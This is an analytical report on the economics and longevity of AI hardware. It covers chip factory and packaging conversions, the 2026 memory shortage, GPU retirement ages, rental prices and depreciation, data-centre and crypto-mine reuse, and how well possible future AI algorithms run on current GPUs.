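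Chip packaging can reuse buildings from a different industry. In August 2024 TSMC agreed to pay about $530 million for a plant in Tainan, Taiwan, where Innolux had made liquid-crystal displays. Innolux had already closed the plant, so converting it had little effect on world display output. The building was large and already had clean rooms, power and water, and TSMC began moving in packaging equipment in 2025. The price was about 2% of IBS's estimate for a 2 nm factory, but it did not include the new machines, which usually cost more than the building.

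Equipment bought to package one generation of AI chips may need changes for the next, even when the algorithms stay the same. Hopper GPUs use a version of TSMC's CoWoS packaging with a single large silicon interposer. Blackwell has two full-size dies and more memory, and a silicon interposer big enough for them would be expensive and fragile. NVIDIA therefore mostly uses CoWoS-L for Blackwell, in which small silicon bridges connect the dies and a cheaper material fills the rest of the interposer. Huang said in January 2025 that TSMC would convert capacity from the older version to CoWoS-L. Neither company has published the cost of the conversion.

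### The memory shortage of 2026

Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, traces the 2026 shortages across several industries to AI's demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers had moved capacity to HBM, which left less for everything else.

Prices then led manufacturers to shift some capacity away from HBM. *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) describes reports that SK Hynix was slowing the conversion of its lines to HBM4, the generation of HBM that Rubin uses, and moving capacity to ordinary DRAM. By July, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* (Wang, 2026), DDR5 had become almost as profitable as HBM. Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly using their spare and flexible capacity for DDR5 and similar products while still making the HBM they had promised to customers.

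Those promises limit how quickly capacity can move. So does competition for factories: every type of memory uses the same ones, so converting a factory can shift a shortage from one product to another. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *NOR Flash and SLC NAND production are under threat* that manufacturers were moving capacity away from two older types of flash, used in many everyday devices, because other chips were more profitable. Makers of those devices may lose their supply even though their demand hasn't changed.

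New factories would relieve the shortage, but they take so long to build that they may open after it has ended. Wang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that investors had begun to worry about oversupply, and Howell raises the same risk. If a glut comes, converting production lines will help less, because a manufacturer gains little by switching from one oversupplied product to another.

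The shortage shows that memory factories carry over to AI fairly well, since companies could redirect a great deal of capacity in a year or two. It also shows that AI firms have to outbid other customers for that capacity, because the machinery is general-purpose and its owners can use it to supply other industries.

### A redesign compared with a new factory

By IBS's figures, a new 2 nm factory costs as much as 39 new chip designs for the same node. If SemiAnalysis is right that designs are cheaper than IBS estimates, the ratio is higher. OpenAI considered building its own factories but, according to Fortune, dropped the idea because of the cost and time. NVIDIA doesn't own any wafer factories either. In the year to January 2026, it spent three times as much on research as on property and equipment.

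The comparison is very different per chip, because a factory serves many designs. If its owner spreads the $28 billion over five years and makes 50,000 wafers a month, the factory costs about $9,300 for each of the three million wafers. If 63 chips the size of an H100 fit on a wafer and half of them work, that is about $300 per working chip. Materials, labour and the manufacturer's profit are extra.

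| Production run | Design cost per chip | Factory cost per chip | Factory time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | $5,000 | $300 | about 2 days |
| 2 million chips | $250 | $300 | about 5 to 6 weeks |

The design and the factory cost about the same per unit for a popular chip, but the design costs far more per unit when few chips are sold. If new algorithms make a chip obsolete after the first 100,000 units, its designer loses most of the $500 million spent on the design, while the factory loses two days of work and can switch to another customer's masks.

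Equipment for stacking HBM and assembling large CoWoS packages is a riskier investment than ordinary wafer lines, because it depends mainly on demand for AI chips, while wafer lines also have customers in phones, PCs and cars. The equipment would suit any future AI that still needs to move a lot of data between large dies, but it would be much harder to use if demand shifted to small, cheap chips.

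Over the few years between generations of algorithms, wafer factories carry over better than installed chips, chip designs or tuned software, because the factories were never specific to an algorithm. Over ten years, the factories' methods carry over better than their machines. For example, TSMC now packages NVIDIA's GPUs with a method it first sold for programmable chips.

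## How long do installed AI chips and their data centres stay useful?

Manufacturers can convert a factory to a new chip design, but owners of installed chips can only decide whether to keep them running. The clearest record of those decisions comes from cloud companies, which rent out chips by the hour and announce when they will stop offering them.

### When clouds retire their chips

| Chip | Cloud | First offered | Shut down | Approximate time on offer |
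|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | Microsoft Azure | 2016 | September 2023 | 7 years |
| K80 | Google Cloud | February 2017 | May 2024 | 7 years |
| P100 | Google Cloud | September 2017 | September 2026 | 9 years |
| V100 | Microsoft Azure | Early 2018 | September 2025 | 7½ years |
| T4 | Google Cloud | Early 2019 | August 2027 (planned) | 8½ years |

The shutdown dates are from Google Cloud and Microsoft. AIwire's *Google Joins Rush to Nvidia Cloud GPUs* (2017) gives Google's starting dates for the K80 and P100. Amazon began renting out the V100 in October 2017, before Azure did, according to AWSInsider (2017).

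Microsoft retired the K80 and P100 because more powerful GPUs had become available and it wanted to keep its service reliable. It told customers that newer GPUs usually make a job cheaper even at a higher hourly price, because they finish it sooner or the customer needs fewer of them. So the old chips still worked, but for most jobs they cost more to use than newer ones. Google linked the K80's shutdown to NVIDIA's June 2022 announcement that it would end support for the chip (Google Cloud), but gave no reason for dropping the P100. Google Cloud's *NVIDIA P100 end of support* recommends moving to the T4 or the newer L4, although Google had scheduled the T4's own shutdown six weeks before the P100's last day.

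Microsoft put off the K80's retirement by a year after hearing from customers who didn't want to stop using it, according to its *Migrate your NC and NC_Promo series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*. Many of the remaining users were students, or companies whose programs had to answer a small, steady stream of requests. These requests were too few to use a faster chip fully, so these users cared more about a low price per hour than a low price per calculation.

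Azure withdrew the V100 a month after NVIDIA's new CUDA releases stopped supporting it, though it kept the chip in some regions until as late as June 2026. A Taiwanese cloud began withdrawing its V100s in August 2026, according to TWSC's *202608 Service Upgrade and Retirement of Selected Old Generation GPU Resource Models*.

These ages only roughly indicate how long a card works. A cloud may have installed its last P100s years after its first, so many cards were probably used for less than nine years. But a chip that leaves one cloud can keep working elsewhere. Azure retired the P100 in 2023, three years before Google did (Microsoft's *Migrate your NCv2 series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*).

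### How often chips fail

Operators mostly publish how often their jobs stop, which is different from how often cards need replacing. The best-known figures are from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Over 54 days, 419 unexpected problems interrupted the job, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory.

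At that rate, there would be about 9 GPU or memory problems a year for every 100 chips. If each problem destroyed a card, 43% of the original cards would be gone after six years. But restarting a machine clears many faults, and Meta did not report how many cards it replaced, so 9% is best read as a pessimistic estimate of the yearly replacement rate.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory replaced about half of the 18,688 NVIDIA K20X cards in its Titan supercomputer between 2015 and 2017, when the machine was three to five years old. The main fault was in the circuit boards, not the GPU chips, and Titan stayed in service until 2019. One bad component can therefore ruin thousands of cards, but Titan's replacement rate is a poor guide to the normal failure rate of a different design.

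Even the pessimistic failure rate of 9% a year would not make old chips uneconomic at today's rents. If a replacement card cost $10,000, replacing failed cards would add about 10 cents to the hourly cost of running each card.

### What old chips still earn

In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave disclosed that it had rented out A100s under a contract that runs into 2029 (CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). NVIDIA introduced the A100 in 2020, so the design will be nine years old by then, though the cards may be newer. CoreWeave did not give the price or the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* adds that CoreWeave had earlier re-rented a batch of H100s at 95% of their original price.

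CoreWeave's chief executive said that older chips were renting for as much as they did "years ago", or more. Its chief financial officer compared current prices only with those of about a year earlier, and said that a very limited part of the fleet was coming up for renewal. So the company has tested the market with few of its old chips so far.

Google has kept some of its chips even longer. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) quotes analysts at Alpine Macro, a research firm, who said Google was running seven- to eight-year-old TPUs "at full utilization". These would be TPU v2s and perhaps v3s. Full utilization here presumably means that every chip is assigned work, not that its arithmetic circuits are always busy. A TPU v2 has only 16 GB of memory, so it is more likely to be running small models than anything close to Google's best.

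Rental prices give broader evidence of how long chips stay useful. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an H100 index that combines many kinds of rental price, and a separate survey of one-year H100 contracts.

| Period | Combined index, per hour | One-year contract, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
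| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | Not given | $2.10–2.70 |

Contract prices rose sharply after October 2025, while the combined index barely moved. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) suggests this is because clouds seldom change their advertised hourly prices, so when demand rises, chips sell out before the price rises. Contract prices are the better guide because most of the rental business uses contracts.

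Later figures are from other sources and do not form one continuous series. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that an index of H100 rental prices from the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September 2026. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions but were advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). By 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price at $2.95.

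There is less public data on the A100. In early 2023 the cloud company Lambda rented out the 40 GB version for $1.10 an hour. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists Massed Compute's hourly prices in October 2026 as $1.35 to $1.38 for an A100 and $2.73 for an H100. The two companies' A100s may differ in memory, but the price has clearly not collapsed. An A100 rents for about half as much as an H100, although its 16-bit arithmetic rate is less than a third of the H100's. Its memory bandwidth is about 60% of the H100's, so many customers are probably paying for bandwidth.

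### When to keep an old chip

The price an owner paid for a chip should not affect the decision to keep it, because that money is already spent. If power and space are plentiful, the owner should keep the chip as long as it earns more in rent than it costs to run, including electricity, space, staff and repairs.

An A100 passes this test easily. NVIDIA rates its server with eight A100s at up to 6.5 kW, or about 1 kW per chip with cooling. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and other running costs are 22 cents an hour per chip, the chip costs 30 cents an hour to run and rents for $1.38 an hour.

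The test is harder if the site can't get more power, because every old chip takes up power that a new one could use. The owner should then compare what old and new chips would earn from the same power, after paying for the new ones. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts (MW) can run about 24,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, or about 480 per MW. The calculation below uses the late-November rent for the B300, the GPU in GB300 systems. It assumes a new chip costs $60,000, including its share of the server and network, paid off over five years at 10% interest.

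| Per megawatt, per hour | A100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,000 | 480 |
| Rent per chip | $1.38 | $10.85 |
| Total rent | $1,380 | $5,208 |
| Running cost | $300 | $300 |
| Payments on new chips | None | $867 |
| Left over | $1,080 | $4,041 |

At these prices the owner should replace the A100s, even though they are still profitable. But replacing them is worthwhile only if a GB300 earns at least $4.68 an hour. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' index put the rent for the B200, a slightly older Blackwell chip, at only $3.68 an hour. If GB300s had rented for that little, keeping the A100s would have been the better choice.

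The calculation also assumes that the owner can buy new chips, rent all of them out and install them in the same building. Many owners of A100s can't do all three, which helps explain why so many A100s are still running.

Linda Li of the recycling company Re-Teck argues that owners should plan a chip's second use before they install it, or they may be left with valuable equipment sitting idle when they replace it (Vincent (2026), in *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*).

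### The dispute over depreciation

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, as a yearly charge called depreciation. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. The longer estimate raises reported profits in the early years but doesn't change the chip itself.

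In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, accused the largest technology companies of assuming too long a useful life for their computing equipment. They were depreciating it over about five or six years, while NVIDIA was releasing a new chip design roughly every year. Burry estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

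Technology companies disagreed in early 2025 about how long servers stay useful. Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years, while Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied at a conference in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Alpine Macro's analysts had made the same point, noting that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first. But newer chips get better software too. Nadella had said a year before the conference that Microsoft didn't want to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation on a single generation of chips, which suggests some sympathy with Burry's concern.

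NVIDIA's Huang went further in October 2026, claiming that the company's chips stay productive for eight years or more and that lending against them carries "the lowest" risk of any asset (TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's AI chips carry "the lowest" risk*). The cloud retirements are consistent with the eight years. The claim about lending is much harder to believe, since the H100's contract price fell by about 40% in the two years to October 2025. Huang, who has an obvious interest in the matter, had also joked in March 2025 that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, you couldn't give Hopper chips away.

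TechSpot reports a similar argument from Elon Musk, that older chips can be more profitable because they do more work per watt. But by NVIDIA's ratings, newer chips do more work per watt. In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 does almost twice as many operations per watt as the A100, and the B200 does almost three times as many as the A100. Older chips can still be more profitable, but only because their owners have already paid for them.

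Rajgopal, who wants companies to publish more about their chips, argues that the two sides are mixing up three separate questions, and knowing that a chip still works doesn't answer any of them. The questions are whether a company spreads the cost over the right number of years, how much it has to spend just to keep its position, and whether the investment earns more than the money would have earned elsewhere.

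Suppose a $40,000 chip earns $8,000 a year after running costs and lasts six years, as its owner expected. Depreciation is $6,667 a year, so the owner correctly reports an annual profit of $1,333. But if investors could earn 10% a year elsewhere, six annual payments of $8,000 are worth only about $34,800 on the day of purchase, so the owner paid about $5,200 too much.

Rajgopal also distinguishes several ways to value a chip, including its current resale price, what it earns inside the company, and the cost of buying the same computing capability new. The first two can differ greatly, particularly at Meta, which uses its chips for its own services and doesn't rent them out. When the cost of buying the same capability new falls quickly, a chip can be economically obsolete while it is still running.

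The industry's total figures do not settle the third question. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* cites an estimate by the analyst Azeem Azhar that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. The remaining $4 billion has to cover electricity, staff and interest. CoreWeave's old and new chips were almost sold out in the second quarter, yet the company lost $626 million after paying $640 million in interest. Its rapid growth makes its losses look worse than a mature business's would, but selling nearly all capacity does not guarantee a profit.

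Burry seems to have been wrong about how soon customers would abandon old chips. But his estimate covers the years to 2028, and high rental prices in 2026 can't show what the chips will earn in the rest of that period.

### How much depends on scarcity

Much of the evidence that AI chips have long useful lives comes from a period when they were scarce. SemiAnalysis reports that before late 2025 most people in the industry expected H100 rents to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. Demand from AI agents and open models then grew faster than supply. The memory shortage also made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or cancelled their orders. By March 2026 the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract had risen almost 40% from its low, to $2.35 an hour, and SemiAnalysis found that half the providers it asked were sold out.

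A shortage of new chips raises the rent of old ones because customers take whatever they can get. The Korean report on September's prices gives this as the likely reason for the H100's price rise. TechSpot mentions reports of B200s selling for 158% of their original price. Equipment that improves every year would not normally sell for more used than new, so prices like these are better evidence of the shortage than of the chips' durability.

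The two years before the shortage are a better guide to ordinary conditions. From late 2023 to October 2025, the middle of the price range for one-year H100 contracts fell from about $2.98 to $1.70 an hour, or 24% a year. An H100 costs about 48 cents an hour to run, on the assumptions used above for the A100. If rent had kept falling at the same rate, it would have reached that running cost in 2030, about six and a half years after late 2023. The design would then be almost eight years old, close to the ages at which cloud providers have retired their chips. The estimate is rough, partly because 2023 was also a year of shortage, so rents may have started unusually high and fallen unusually fast.

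Scarcity therefore seems to affect how much owners earn from an old chip more than whether it is worth running. Without the shortage, an H100 could still have run for years, but its owner would have earned much less and might not have recovered the purchase price.

The shortage may already be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of NVIDIA servers in November 2026. In EconoTimes' prices for the end of that month, the B300 fell 5.7% in a week, while the H200, an H100 with more memory, rose 14.7%. A few weeks of prices are not enough to establish whether the shortage is ending, but a lasting glut would be the first real test of the A100 and H100 since agents became popular.

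### Why new chips may not fit old buildings

A data centre's building and grid connection can last for decades, so they may outlast several generations of chips. But each new generation needs more power per rack. Many older data centres supply 5 to 10 kW per rack, enough for one server with eight A100s. NVIDIA's Blackwell rack with 72 GPUs needs about 120 kW and weighs almost 1.5 tonnes. In 2025 the company announced plans for a 600 kW rack.

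An old hall with 1,000 racks of 10 kW each would have 10 MW of power, enough for only 83 of the Blackwell racks, so most of the floor would be empty. The owner would also need much heavier power cables to each rack, and perhaps a stronger floor.

Cooling is the bigger change. Air that warms by 15°C has to flow through a rack at about 6.6 cubic metres per second to carry away 120 kW of heat. Water can do the same job at about 1.9 litres per second. NVIDIA therefore cools the processors in its 72-GPU racks by running liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. A hall built for air cooling needs pipes, pumps and heat exchangers before it can house these racks.

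Some companies have preferred to start again, as Meta did in late 2022 when it cancelled the expansion of its data centre in Odense, Denmark, because it was redesigning its buildings for AI. Others can keep using an old hall by installing air-cooled servers, which NVIDIA and its partners still sell. A100s already in an old hall also stay in use longer, because newer chips that don't fit there can't take over their power supply.

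### From cryptocurrency mining to AI

Cryptocurrency mines are an extreme case, because their ASICs are useless for AI and their buildings are often simple sheds with large fans. A mine can shut down for an afternoon when electricity is expensive, so it doesn't need backup generators, and a basic internet connection is enough. AI customers usually require reliable power and cooling, and fast fibre links.

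Cryptocurrency mines have land, substations and permission to draw a lot of power from the grid, which a new site can wait years to get. Converting a mine into an AI data centre can still cost far more than buying it, as Galaxy Digital's Helios site in Texas shows. Galaxy bought the mine in December 2022 for $65 million from an owner that was short of cash. It later leased the site to CoreWeave and closed the mine. In 2025 it borrowed $1.4 billion to cover 80% of the cost of the first phase of conversion, which puts the total for that phase at about $1.75 billion for 133 MW of computing equipment.

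| Item | Cost per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Buying the Helios mine (about 180 MW) | $0.4 million |
| Converting the first phase of Helios (133 MW) | $13 million |
| AI servers for 200 MW at another former miner, IREN | $29 million |

The original mine was therefore a very small part of the cost. Galaxy kept the site and the power connection and paid for nearly everything else that an AI data centre needs. The power connection was probably worth far more than its share of the purchase price, because it let Galaxy start years earlier than a developer building on an empty field.

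IREN, an Australian mining company, reused existing buildings in British Columbia, replacing the mining machines with air-cooled GPUs. In Texas, it is putting up new liquid-cooled buildings on its mining campus for Microsoft, which signed a five-year, $9.7 billion contract in November 2025. The last figure in the table comes from IREN's agreement to buy $5.8 billion of servers and related equipment from Dell for that contract.

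Conversions can also run late. Core Scientific, which went through bankruptcy as a miner, has been converting several sites for CoreWeave. In November 2025 CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year because of delays at a partner's data centre, reportedly Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas.

Shutting down working AI chips during a conversion can cost their owner more than the building work. At $13 million per megawatt, paid over 20 years at 10% interest, a conversion adds about $174 an hour to the cost of each megawatt. That is small compared with the gap of almost $3,000 an hour between the GB300s and the A100s in the earlier calculation. But an owner who has to switch off a megawatt of A100s for a year of building work gives up about $9.5 million. A miner with unprofitable machines loses much less by shutting down, so a mine is easier to convert than a busy data centre full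 of old GPUs.

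## Would today's AI hardware suit a different kind of AI?

Even a working chip in a building that can still power it is worth little for AI if the next important algorithm runs badly on it. Researchers can't test an algorithm that doesn't exist yet, but they have measured how well several possible successors to today's language models run on current chips.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a successor to today's AI that learns much as the human brain does. He doubts that GPUs would be the best chips for it but thinks they would work well enough after some software development. He expects most of that development to happen before the algorithm looks important. People already use GPUs for many programs that aren't neural networks.

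Byrnes also expects such an AI to need very little hardware. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 card could run an AI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, after developers had spent a few years improving it. The estimate starts from the 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals that pass through the brain's synapses (the connections between neurons) each second, and allows one arithmetic operation per signal. Byrnes would then divide the total by perhaps 100, because running an algorithm directly takes far less computation than simulating the cells that carry it out. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes doesn't justify the size of the reduction. Forecasters on the prediction site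 Metaculus expected human-level AI to need about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, 3,000 times the upper end of Byrnes's range before the reduction.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, is more worried about training. *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* describes how training could become highly serial and leave large GPU clusters mostly idle. Today thousands of GPUs work on different examples at the same time and then combine their corrections. That would stop working if the best method took billions of tiny training steps that each depended on the one before. A return to recurrent networks could have the same effect, as could a training method that learned more from each step but was hard to divide among machines. Gwern puts the probability of such a change below 25%.

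### Half a year or 25 years

Gwern imagines a chip that completes a training step in 1 millisecond, while the best GPU takes 50. A company training a model on the fast chip for half a year would complete about 16 billion steps. A competitor with GPUs would need 25 years to do the same, and adding more GPUs wouldn't help.

Amdahl's law gives a way to test this:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Here *s* is the share of the original running time that is serial, and *N* is the number of machines. Gwern's example assumes that *s* is 100%. The table starts from the same 25-year run and varies *s*.

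| Serial share | Greatest possible speed-up | Shortest possible run | Machines needed to finish in half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1× | 25 years | Impossible |
| 10% | 10× | 2½ years | Impossible |
| 5% | 20× | 15 months | Impossible |
| 1% | 100× | 3 months | 99 |

The competitor can catch up only if less than 2% of the run is serial, so the example doesn't depend on training being completely serial. Even if the competitor did catch up, that wouldn't make a large cluster useful. With a serial share of 1%, 10,000 machines would finish the run 99 times faster than one machine, so about 99% of their capacity would be wasted.

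The law also limits how much the fast chip helps. If the chip speeds up 95% of each step by a factor of 50 and leaves the other 5% unchanged, the whole step becomes only 14.5 times faster. The competitor would then be about seven years behind instead of 25. Gwern's evidence also doesn't support a 50-fold advantage, since the language-model example is a Cerebras system that generates text 20 times faster than H100s. Training needs more memory than generating text, so such a gap would probably be harder to achieve in training.

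Serial work could become more important for theoretical reasons too. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that planning, physical simulation and mathematical reasoning include problems that no reasonable number of parallel processors can solve quickly. It compares easy sudoku puzzles, in which a player can fill many squares independently, with hard ones, in which each square depends on others. The paper calls on chip designers to build faster serial machines as well as more parallel ones.

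Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument concerns the hardest cases of each problem, and that a parallel method may solve most practical cases or approximate the answer well enough. Language models can also already do serial work by writing out a long chain of reasoning one token at a time. This makes poor use of a GPU's arithmetic circuits, but it happens when the model is running, whereas Gwern's scenario requires training itself to become serial.

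### Five properties that matter

Besides parallelism, an algorithm's suitability for a GPU also depends on its arithmetic intensity and how regularly it accesses memory. An H100 needs an arithmetic intensity of about 295 operations per byte to keep its 16-bit matrix units busy. Regular access matters because a GPU fetches neighbouring numbers together and wastes most of each fetch if the program uses only one of them.

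Branching is a problem because each set of 32 threads shares its instructions. If half the threads take one path and half take another, the set runs both paths in turn. The algorithm should also tolerate low-precision numbers, because the H100's matrix units do almost 15 times as many 16-bit floating-point operations per second as its ordinary cores do 32-bit ones.

The table gives a rough rating for several candidates, based mostly on experiments from 2025 and 2026.

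| Candidate | Parallelism | Arithmetic intensity | Regular memory access | Little branching | Short numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-space models, in training | Good | Good | Good | Good | Probably good |
| General nonlinear recurrent networks, in training | Poor | Mixed | Good | Good | Unclear |
| Diffusion language models | Good | Good | Good | Good | Probably good |
| Tree search with a tiny network | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |
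| Tree search with a language model | Good | Mixed | Good | Good | Good |
| Networks with scattered zeros | Good | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Good |
| Simulated brain cells | Good | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Mixed |

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network updates a stored state with every token, so the obvious way to train it is one token at a time. State-space models such as Mamba avoid this by keeping each update linear. If one update turns the state *h* into 2*h* + 1 and the next turns it into 3*h* + 4, together they give 3(2*h* + 1) + 4 = 6*h* + 7, which is another update of the same kind. A GPU can combine many neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and process 1,024 tokens in 10 rounds.

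Nonlinear updates don't combine as easily. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) got round this by guessing all the states at once. They replaced each update with a linear approximation near the guess, solved the linear version in parallel and repeated the process with the improved guess. Three repetitions were enough for their networks. The method was up to 665 times faster than a simple program that handled one token at a time. It let them train recurrent networks with 7 billion parameters that predicted text about as well as Transformers of similar size.

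Such work can also run on several GPUs at once. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) reports that splitting a million-step sequence across four GPUs cut the calculation time from 209 milliseconds on one GPU to 52 milliseconds.

But Danieli and colleagues had to change the networks to fit the method. Combining two updates means multiplying two matrices. If the matrices are full and the state has 1,000 numbers, this takes a billion multiplications, compared with about a million for one ordinary update. So the researchers followed Mamba's example and gave the matrices a simpler structure with far fewer entries to multiply. The method also needs to converge quickly, and *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) shows that this kind of approach is efficient for models whose behaviour is predictable.

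Other nonlinear networks generally still have to be trained one token at a time, according to *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026). *ParaTTT* (2026) gives a new example, M²RNN, which needs sequential passes in both directions. These networks come closest to Gwern's scenario. Developers might want them because theory suggests they can do some calculations that a fixed-depth Transformer can't do in a single pass.

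### Diffusion language models

Diffusion models, which refine many tokens together, can use the arithmetic circuits so heavily that arithmetic speed becomes the limit. On an A100, this happens above 153 operations per byte of data moved from memory; below that, memory bandwidth is the limit. In a simulation of that chip, *CDLM* (2025) reports about 1 operation per byte for ordinary text generation for one user and about 439 for a full diffusion model.

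A chip can be fully busy and still produce text slowly, however, if the model needs more computation to write the same text. Suppose a model receives a prompt of 128 tokens and writes 128 more. An ordinary language model processes each of the 256 tokens about once. A simple diffusion model processes all 256 in every round, and developers commonly use as many rounds as there are new tokens. With 128 rounds, the diffusion model processes 32,768 tokens, counting repeats, which is 128 times as many.

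In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2025) compared a diffusion model with an ordinary model on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, each with 8 billion parameters. The diffusion model was slower except when both the prompt and the answer were short. Working on the text in blocks made the diffusion model two to three times faster, but it was still slower than the ordinary model when it used one round per token. On an A100 serving several users, the ordinary model kept gaining speed up to a batch size of 16, while the diffusion model levelled off at a batch size of about 8.

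The number of rounds therefore matters more than the fit with the chip. Kim and colleagues note that Google and Inception Labs have advertised diffusion models much faster than the open ones in this test, claiming up to ten times the speed of ordinary models. Existing GPUs could run those models.

### Tree search

Tree search, which game-playing programs use to plan ahead, seems much less suited to GPUs. The program follows a path through a tree of possible moves, adds a new position, estimates who is winning and updates the statistics along the path. It then uses the updated statistics to choose its next path.

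In *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search*, Molom-Ochir, Morris and colleagues (2026) timed 5,000 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search on a small Go board. An ordinary processor took 111 milliseconds and an H100 GPU took 3,639. When a small neural network evaluated the positions, the ordinary processor took 64 milliseconds and the H100 took 240.

The larger gap comes from one GPU program, which spent 68% of its time updating statistics because it kept launching small kernels and its threads competed to change the same counters. The neural network also had only about 16,000 parameters. The researchers were arguing for a rival chip, on which two of them have a patent application.

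When a language model chooses the steps, the search itself takes a negligible share of the computing time. *DeepSearch* (2025) reports that generating text on the GPU took 1,061 milliseconds per tree, more than 99% of the total. *ETS* (2025) explains that memory bandwidth usually limits this kind of search, as it does other text generation. GPUs therefore suit this search about as well as they suit today's language models. Gwern reaches a similar conclusion, reasoning that separate machines can explore separate branches. Companies that had built one giant cluster for training might have overpaid by 20%, but the cluster would still be useful.

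### Networks full of zeros

A program can skip the zeros in a network, so a network with many zeros should need less computation. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models in which more than 99% of the values inside the feed-forward layers were zero, with almost no loss of quality. These layers contain most of a language model's parameters. Even with kernels the researchers wrote for the H100, the models ran only about 20% faster.

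Amdahl's law explains part of the shortfall. Feed-forward layers can account for about 80% of a large model's arithmetic, and each has three matrices. The program has to multiply by the first matrix in full to find where the zeros are. If it then skips 99% of the work for the other two, 34% of the layer's arithmetic remains. The whole model still has to do 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.34, or 47%, of the original work, so the best speed-up is about 2.1 times. The rest comes from the hardware. Cetin and colleagues note that NVIDIA's official kernels for such work are often slower than kernels that multiply all the zeros.

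*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) explains that scattered zeros break up the regular blocks that GPUs move efficiently and usually keep programs from using Tensor Cores. Zeros grouped in blocks are much easier to exploit. In *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026), a custom kernel for a sparse layer ran 1.49 times as fast as the full version with 16 × 16 blocks and 2.33 times as fast with 64 × 64 blocks.

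Hooker predicted in 2020 that the next few generations of chips or kernels would correct the bias against scattered zeros. Six years later the kernels have improved, but the bias remains. Existing GPUs can run networks with scattered zeros well, but their owners gain very little from using such networks.

### Simulated brain cells

Spiking networks are closer to biology. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and sends a signal, or spike, only when the total crosses a threshold.

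*Tricking AI chips into Simulating the Human Brain* (2023), by Landsmeer, Engelen and colleagues, was an early test of AI chips on this kind of work. They ran a highly detailed simulation of the inferior olive, a brain region that helps control movement. With 125,000 cells, an A100 was 28 times faster than an ordinary processor, and Google's TPU v3 was 1,208 times faster. These figures may overstate both chips' advantage, because one of the programs for the ordinary processor used only one of the processor's 16 cores when the simulated cells were connected.

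Those connections also slowed the GPU. Without them, the A100 was about four times as fast as the TPU. An average of ten connections per cell made the A100 4.6 times slower on small networks and 141 times slower on a network of a million cells. Groq's chip was the fastest on small networks but did some calculations at reduced precision. When Landsmeer and colleagues added strong outside signals, the simulated voltages on Groq's chip rose to almost 10³⁷ millivolts.

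More recent work shows how much depends on memory. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a small patch of cortex with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses on four of Graphcore's IPUs. They used much simpler neurons than Landsmeer's. They also collected the best published results for other hardware.

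| Hardware | Speed compared with the living brain |
|---|---|
| Two servers with ordinary processors | 1.9× |
| One RTX 4090 | 3.7× |
| 35 boards with reconfigurable chips | about 20× |
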